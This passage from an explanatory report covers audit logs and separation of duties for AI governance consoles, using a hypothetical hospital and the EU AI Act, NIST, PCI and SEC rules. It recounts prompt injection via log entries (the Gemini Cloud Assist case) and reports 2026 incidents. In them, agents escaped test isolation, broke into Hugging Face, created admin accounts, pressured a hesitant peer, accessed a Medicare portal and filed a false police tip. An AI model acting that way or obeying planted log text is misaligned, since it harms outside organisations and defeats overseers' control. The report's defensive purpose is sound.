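The hospital should therefore use the supplier's log as a second source and regularly export a copy to a store that neither its console administrators nor the supplier can change. If the two later disagree, a checkpoint that a witness signed at the time can show which one changed. A clinic that can afford only one outside log should buy it from a company other than its console's supplier and have someone outside the IT team control deletion. The contract should name that person as the one to notify if records go missing, so that the warning doesn't go only to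 the administrator whose actions the log records.

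## What changes when AI agents can use the console or read its logs?

The hospital's controls so far are designed for people to change the settings and read the log. AI agents can now do both jobs, which need different permissions. The main danger is giving both jobs to one agent, because an outsider could get a sentence into the log that leads the agent to switch off a filter.

### Three roles for agents

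| Role | Example at the hospital | What it needs | What it should never hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged agent | Summarises referrals | Access to approved models and tools, under its own identity | Power to change or delete log entries, turn off logging or choose the name that the log records |
| Log reader | Checks the night's log and advises the security team | Permission to read masked entries and submit a report | Power to change settings, close alerts, delete entries or send anything outside the hospital |
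| Acting agent | Drafts policy changes, rejects faulty requests or suspends a misbehaving application | Permission for a few named operations | Power over log settings, roles, accounts or approval rules, or the final say on a sensitive change |

The billing agent received a key with the top role, so it could do almost everything in the last column. The hospital should give each agent its own key, with only one role per key.

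An agent should have no control over the log of its own actions. NIST's cybersecurity centre has asked for logs that agents can't tamper with. For the hospital, this means the gateway or the tool writes each entry, using its append-only credential, and sends it to the outside store. An agent's own account may help explain an action, but it is weak evidence. Researchers at Anthropic have published case studies that include an agent altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. They chose the cases to make abstract risks concrete, so the cases aren't evidence of how often agents do this.

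Agents may also gain powers that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, according to OpenAI's technical report. If agents can become administrators of a server, a log stored only on that server is not safe from them.

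An agent that can act is safest when it can only add restrictions to the system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check of this kind that the company uses in its own testing. When a model tries to escape a test environment, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The hospital could similarly let an agent suspend an application but require a person to restart it. The agent could still stop the discharge letters by mistake, or because somebody tricked it, so the hospital should limit how many applications the agent can suspend before a person steps in.

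### Why can't an AI reader trust the log?

Outsiders write part of almost every log. A request log may contain a referral letter from another clinic, and a login log may contain whatever a stranger typed as a username. Suppose a referral includes a sentence stating that the 02:10 filter change was approved maintenance. A person would find this odd, but a language model receives its instructions and the log entries as one stream of text, so it may accept the sentence as fact or follow it as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

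The security company Tenable found such a weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises logs for Google Cloud customers. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* explains that text planted in a log entry could make the assistant show a phishing link or misuse other services connected to it. The text was hidden unless the user opened the full entry. Tenable rated the flaw medium severity and later presented it with two other Gemini flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*.

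Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. Google's log summaries no longer contain clickable links, which removes an easy way to harm the user. But a summary without links can still be wrong, for example if planted text leads the assistant to leave out the 02:10 entry.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a failure of authorisation, in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the person it works for. The clinic that sent the referral has no right to change the hospital's filters, but an agent with that right might act on the clinic's words. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in log text may help, but withholding permission to change the filters is more reliable because the agent may not always obey.

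A log reader without such permissions can still mislead the people it advises. The hospital can reduce this risk by making the reader cite each entry it relies on by number, and by having an ordinary program compare its report with the store. If the store holds 20 settings changes and the report covers 19, a person should look at the missing one.

An AI agent that reads a gateway's log also should not send its own model requests through that gateway. In Obsidian Security's demonstration, a compromised gateway changed the input to a safety check, and it could change the agent's input in the same way.

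### Who acted?

Software often logs in through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Several agents may share one account. Other agents use the login token of the person they work for. Both arrangements are convenient but can hide who acted. The table shows what the hospital's log might contain if an agent switched off the patient-name filter.

| How the agent logs in | Who switched off the filter, according to the log | What an investigator still doesn't know |
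|---|---|---|
| Through a service account that three agents share | "Automation" | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| With administrator A's token | Administrator A | Whether A or an agent acted |
| Under its own identity, linked to A's request | The policy agent, on a task from A | Whether A meant the task to include this change |

When an AI agent uses an administrator's token, the administrator can be blamed for something the agent did while the administrator was asleep. Because both use the same token, a dishonest administrator could also switch off a filter by hand and blame the agent.

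OpenAI had given many of its research tasks the same login for an internal server that supplied software packages, and its agents used it to leave messages for one another. A log that recorded only the login couldn't have shown which agent wrote which message. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new tasks.

Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents, which means checking an agent's authority each time it uses a tool. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep those actions within what the person delegated, and challenge them afterwards.

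They also separate two histories that an investigator needs: who passed authority to whom, and where the text that influenced the agent came from. The hospital's log should therefore record the person, the agent, the task, the versions of the model and its instructions, any approval, and a reference to the documents the agent had read. If a referral misled the agent, the first history would lead only to administrator A, and the second to the referral. The gateway should take the agent's identity from its credential, not from what the agent says about itself.

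### Can a second agent approve the request?

Two-person approval works because the second person might notice what the first one missed or refuse to approve a change they think is wrong. A second agent may do neither. An administrator who can edit both agents' instructions can request a change through one and approve it through the other. If both agents run on the same model, text that deceives the first will probably deceive the second.

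An agent that checks another agent's actions against the same instructions can miss harmful actions that those instructions don't prohibit. In a July 2026 incident at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A second agent checking the action against the same instructions would have found no rule against it.

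Suppose each of two agents wrongly accepts 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only 1%. But suppose a weakness they share makes both accept the same 8%, and the rest of each agent's mistakes are independent. Each agent then wrongly accepts about 2.2% of the remaining 92%, and the share that gets past both is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.08

The second agent has cut the risk only from 10% to 8%, although the hospital might have expected 1%. Two models from different suppliers would probably share fewer weaknesses, but both would still read the same request, including any misleading text in it.

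Agents can also put pressure on one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it doubted that running code on Hugging Face's systems was authorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. Nobody had appointed the second agent as an approver, so the incident didn't test a designed approval system. But OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, which would be a weakness in an approver.

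The hospital could still use an agent as an extra check. The agent could reject a faulty request or point out a risk, but a person would have to approve sensitive changes.

### Records and delay in the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. The companies connected the agents to the break-in by comparing records each had kept separately.

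OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. An alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but they decided the test could continue. After the outage, responders found on 5 July that someone had taken over the package server, but the leaders of the response did not grasp the importance of the message board. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people who saw the records either did not recognise what they meant or did not tell others.

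In the second incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI found this only when it reviewed old activity after the Hugging Face incident. The table uses Australian dates for the portal.

| Incident | Date of the action | Developer found it | Affected organisation heard from the developer |
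|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Week of 5 October |

For the portal, finding the record took up to 54 days, and telling the Australian government took at least another 29. A log that kept entries for only 30 days would have lost this one before anyone looked. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, adds that OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

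The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed, and it apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). An organisation that receives such a notice should keep its own logs from the period, because the developer's account may change.

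Anthropic's delays were similar. It began reviewing transcripts of its security tests on 23 July and found incidents dating back to April. On 9 October it reported more unintended actions on outside websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic describes most of these as Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task, and says they had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

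The Philadelphia tip was in this group. Claude wrote it as if it were someone who recalled seeing a suspect, and left the name and contact fields blank. The police system marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of the tip's origin from Anthropic and called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

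Most of these details come from the companies whose models caused the incidents. OpenAI brought in outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to review the Hugging Face case. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the break-in and left out the separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's records are stronger evidence because OpenAI did not control them.

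### AI readers, fixed rules and people

The best argument for having AI read logs is the amount of text. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the hospital's 5,000 daily requests would need about 42 hours to read one day's log. Developers have far more to read. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

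AI agents can also read logs quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with first detecting the break-in. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days. Commercial models had refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The hospital should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

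OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads its models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved the system knowing what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different.

Fixed rules work better when the hospital already knows what to look for. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the patient-name filter is off would catch the 02:10 change within seconds, and no sentence in a referral could stop the alarm. But a rule can't catch a problem that nobody thought to describe. For example, agents might use folder names to pass messages without breaking any rule.

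The decision of 27 June shows that human approval has limits too. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter procedure for serious alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity therefore no longer continues by default when the evidence is unclear.

The hospital can combine all three. Fixed rules should check the settings and send alarms straight to the security team, and people should read every settings change, since there may be only 20 a day. The AI reader can search the 5,000 requests for anything unusual. If it flagged 1% of them, a person would have 50 to review each day, which would take 100 minutes at two minutes each. The AI reader should be able to add alarms but never cancel them. An outsider who deceives it could then waste the team's time or hide something from the AI reader, but couldn't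 silence the fixed rules.

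## What do laws and standards require, and when is a log believed?

A rule about logs can require that a log exists, that the organisation keeps it for a set time, that nobody can change it unnoticed, or that someone independent controls it. The EU's AI Act is fairly clear about existence and retention, but has little on protection and nothing on independence. Rules for card payments and US stockbrokers are stricter. A court may still distrust a log if the people running the system could alter its records, as happened to the Post Office in 2019.

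### The EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and check how it works in use. The article specifies log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those entries include when each use began and ended, and who verified the results.

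Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, such as data protection law, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, a condition that the short summary above the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves out. The condition matters when a supplier stores the log, because the hospital and the supplier could each assume that the other has to keep it.

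The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hospital administrator who deletes a log entry through the console is authorised, is not a third party, and has exploited no vulnerability. Read literally, none of these four articles requires the hospital to prevent or detect the deletion of the 02:10 entry by the administrator who switched off the filter.

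The duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change the wording of the four articles.

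Some organisations have longer to comply. Under the European Union's amendment, a system already in use before the date it sets generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where equivalent product-safety laws can limit some of the Act's requirements, possibly including logging.

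The hospital may not have a high-risk system. A model that drafts discharge letters probably isn't high-risk, but a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be. The same gateway could carry both, so the hospital should check each use separately.

The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can order a company to retain data and documents, and can seal records during an inspection. These powers help once the office suspects a problem, but they can't restore an entry that somebody has already deleted.

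### Do the draft standards demand tamper-evidence?

Many providers will apply the Act through technical standards. These are voluntary, but if the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements. Two standards on logging were still in preparation in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). CEN, the European standards body, lists both for publication around the end of May and mid-June 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the December deadline.

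The draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists checking log data for tampering among the things that logging "can include". In standards, "can" describes a possibility, not a requirement. The draft does require an organisation to identify its own requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality, so each company decides whether its log needs tamper-evidence.

*EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association VDE, adds that the draft calls for secure backups of logs that organisations must keep for legal reasons. The draft also lets each organisation decide in its governance scheme who can read, write or delete logs. The hospital's scheme could give all three powers to the same four administrators.

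CEN's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) has a clause on log protection, though its wording may change before publication. The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so missing entries breach it as well as altered ones. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires its log to last until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

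The clearest requirement for tamper-evidence is in ETSI's *Require tamper-evident audit logs for administrative actions affecting managed assets*, a proposed change to another draft European standard. It would require products to record changes to roles, settings, credentials and policies, and to protect those records with a hash chain or an equivalent. This is close to what the hospital needs, but it is only a proposal. A plain hash chain could also pass the proposal's test because it reveals a single edited record, but an administrator could recompute the whole chain to hide the edit.

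ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft standard on audit trails for electronic health records, excludes logs for system management and system security. So a hospital could follow it completely and still have no record that someone switched off a filter in its AI gateway.

### NIST's controls

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more explicit about who should control a log. US federal agencies have to use it, and the hospital could adopt it voluntarily. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to write down which duties need different people and set account permissions to match. NIST leaves the list to the organisation, so the hospital could comply with a list that omits the log.

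STIGViewer's copy of control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when they detect any of these. Open Security Architecture notes that the alert requirement is new in the current revision. As with Article 15, the word "unauthorised" limits what the requirement covers. If the hospital has authorised its administrators to delete old entries, a deletion by one of them may not count as unauthorised.

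AU-9 also has seven additions, which NIST calls enhancements. They appear in *Audit and Accountability*, a copy of the 2026 catalogue from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. NIST sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a failure could do, and sets a minimum list of controls, called a baseline, for each level.

| Enhancement | In plain words | Baselines that include it |
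|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Write the log to hardware that can't overwrite it | None |
| AU-9(2) | Regularly store the log on a physically different system | High |
| AU-9(3) | Use cryptography to protect the integrity of the log and its tools | High |
| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | Moderate and high |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to move or delete chosen log information | None |
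| AU-9(6) | Give some privileged users permission to read the log but not change it | None |
| AU-9(7) | Keep the log on a machine with a different operating system | None |

A low-impact system can therefore meet its baseline without any of the seven. Even AU-9(2) requires only that the log be kept on a different machine, which the same administrator may control. It therefore does not provide an off-platform log unless the hospital also applies AU-9(4) and excludes its console administrators.

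NIST has started to adapt the catalogue to AI through control overlays, which select and adjust existing controls for a particular use. A concept paper in August 2025 proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI development. The hospital doesn't have to wait for them, because AC-5 and AU-9 already fit a governance console as well as they fit any other system.

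Broader guidance on AI agents is less precise. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with traceable identity and human oversight. The principles appear in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. This suggests wide expert support for auditability, but the principle isn't law. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the practices and evidence behind some principles are much more mature than those behind others.

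### Stricter rules for card payments and stockbrokers

Companies that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. Under requirement 10.3, only people whose job requires it may read the logs, and individuals must not be able to modify them. The company must promptly back the logs up to a secure central server or to media that are hard to alter. It also needs software that raises an alarm when existing entries change, so the standard in effect requires tamper-evident logs. A separate requirement is to keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately.

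From 1997, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4(f) required stockbrokers that kept their required records electronically to use write-once storage. A 2022 amendment lets them instead keep a complete audit trail of each record. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and the broker must be able to re-create the original. An audit trail suits ordinary databases better, but it works only if the person who changes a record can't also change the trail.

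The same amendment relaxed the rule on independence. Brokers previously needed an outside party with access to the records that had promised to give them to regulators. A senior executive of the broker can now make that promise instead.

| Rule | Must a log or record exist? | How long must it last? | Must it be protected from change? | Must someone independent control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | At least six months | Not explicitly | No |
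| NIST's moderate baseline | Yes | The organisation decides | Yes, from unauthorised change | Partly: only some privileged users may manage logging |
| PCI DSS | Yes | 12 months | Yes, with an alarm for changes | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | Yes, for the records a broker has to keep | Three or six years for most records | Yes, by write-once storage or a full audit trail | No; an outside party is now optional |

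The payment and broker rules show that regulators and industry bodies can write enforceable rules about altered records, and that many companies can follow them. The payment and broker rules don't apply to the hospital's AI console just because the hospital takes cards or its bank uses a broker.

### The Post Office and Horizon

A regulator asks whether an organisation has the right controls, while a court may have to decide whether to believe a particular record. In December 2019, the High Court in London had to do so in *Bates v Post Office*. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied, had shown shortfalls in the accounts of many Post Office branches. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran those branches and prosecuted hundreds of them. About 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office.

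The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust, and for years it had denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely. Mr Justice Fraser found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the sub-postmaster knowing. For several years, the logs of their most powerful access recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between.

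The possibility of undetected changes removed a reason to trust the accounts, even though the judge didn't find that Fujitsu's staff had framed anyone. If only the sub-postmaster could have changed a branch's figures, a shortfall would have pointed to the sub-postmaster. But bugs and Fujitsu's staff could change them too, so the figures alone couldn't show who was responsible.

Parliament repealed a stricter test for computer evidence in 1999, and criminal courts in England then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Prosecuted sub-postmasters had to find that evidence, but had little chance of doing so without access to Fujitsu's systems. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of them.

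Suppose the hospital dismisses administrator A for switching off the filter at 02:10, and its only evidence is a console log that three colleagues could edit. A's lawyer could ask who else was able to write that entry, whether their access left a record, and whether anything outside the console supports the entry. If a witness had countersigned a checkpoint at 02:15, the hospital could show that nobody had altered the entry since then. The hospital would still have to answer the suggestion that a colleague had used A's password. A session recording or a login with A's physical security key would be better evidence on that point.

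*Bates* was a civil case about an accounting system, and a tribunal elsewhere might treat an AI console's log differently. But A's objection would be reasonable in any court, and the hospital couldn't answer it by proving it had kept the log for six months.

### What compliance shows

A certificate or a successful audit usually shows that certain controls existed when somebody checked. It doesn't show that every log entry is true or that the controls were working at any other time. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly says that teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer, rules for when to intervene, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. A policy that promises six months of log retention is weak evidence, and retrieving a five-month-old entry and matching it to an outside copy is much stronger.

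A log can also meet a narrow reading of the law and still miss what went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI do high-risk work together. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A hospital's log might show that a doctor approved a discharge letter, for example, but not that the doctor had two minutes to check 30 of them. Regulators may not accept the paper's reading, since Article 12 requires logging only of events "relevant for" its stated purposes.

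There are good reasons to keep the rules flexible. The introduction to CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 argues that nobody can fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that logging adds cost and can slow the system down. Specific rules also become outdated. The SEC, for example, required one type of storage for 25 years before it accepted an alternative. A clinic with one IT employee could also struggle to follow a rule written for a bank.

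However, a flexible rule lets an organisation decide how well to protect evidence that could be used against it. At the hospital, the four administrators might write the risk assessment that determines whether anyone else should hold the log. Optional protections are also easy to postpone. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt good practice.

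Regulators could get most of both benefits by specifying the result and leaving the method open. A rule could require that nobody who can change a console's settings can alter or delete its audit log unnoticed. A bank might meet it with write-once storage and witnesses, and a clinic with a cheap outside log that the practice manager controls. An auditor could test either setup by asking the administrator with the most access to try to remove a harmless test entry, then checking whether the outside copy survived and whether anyone received an alert.
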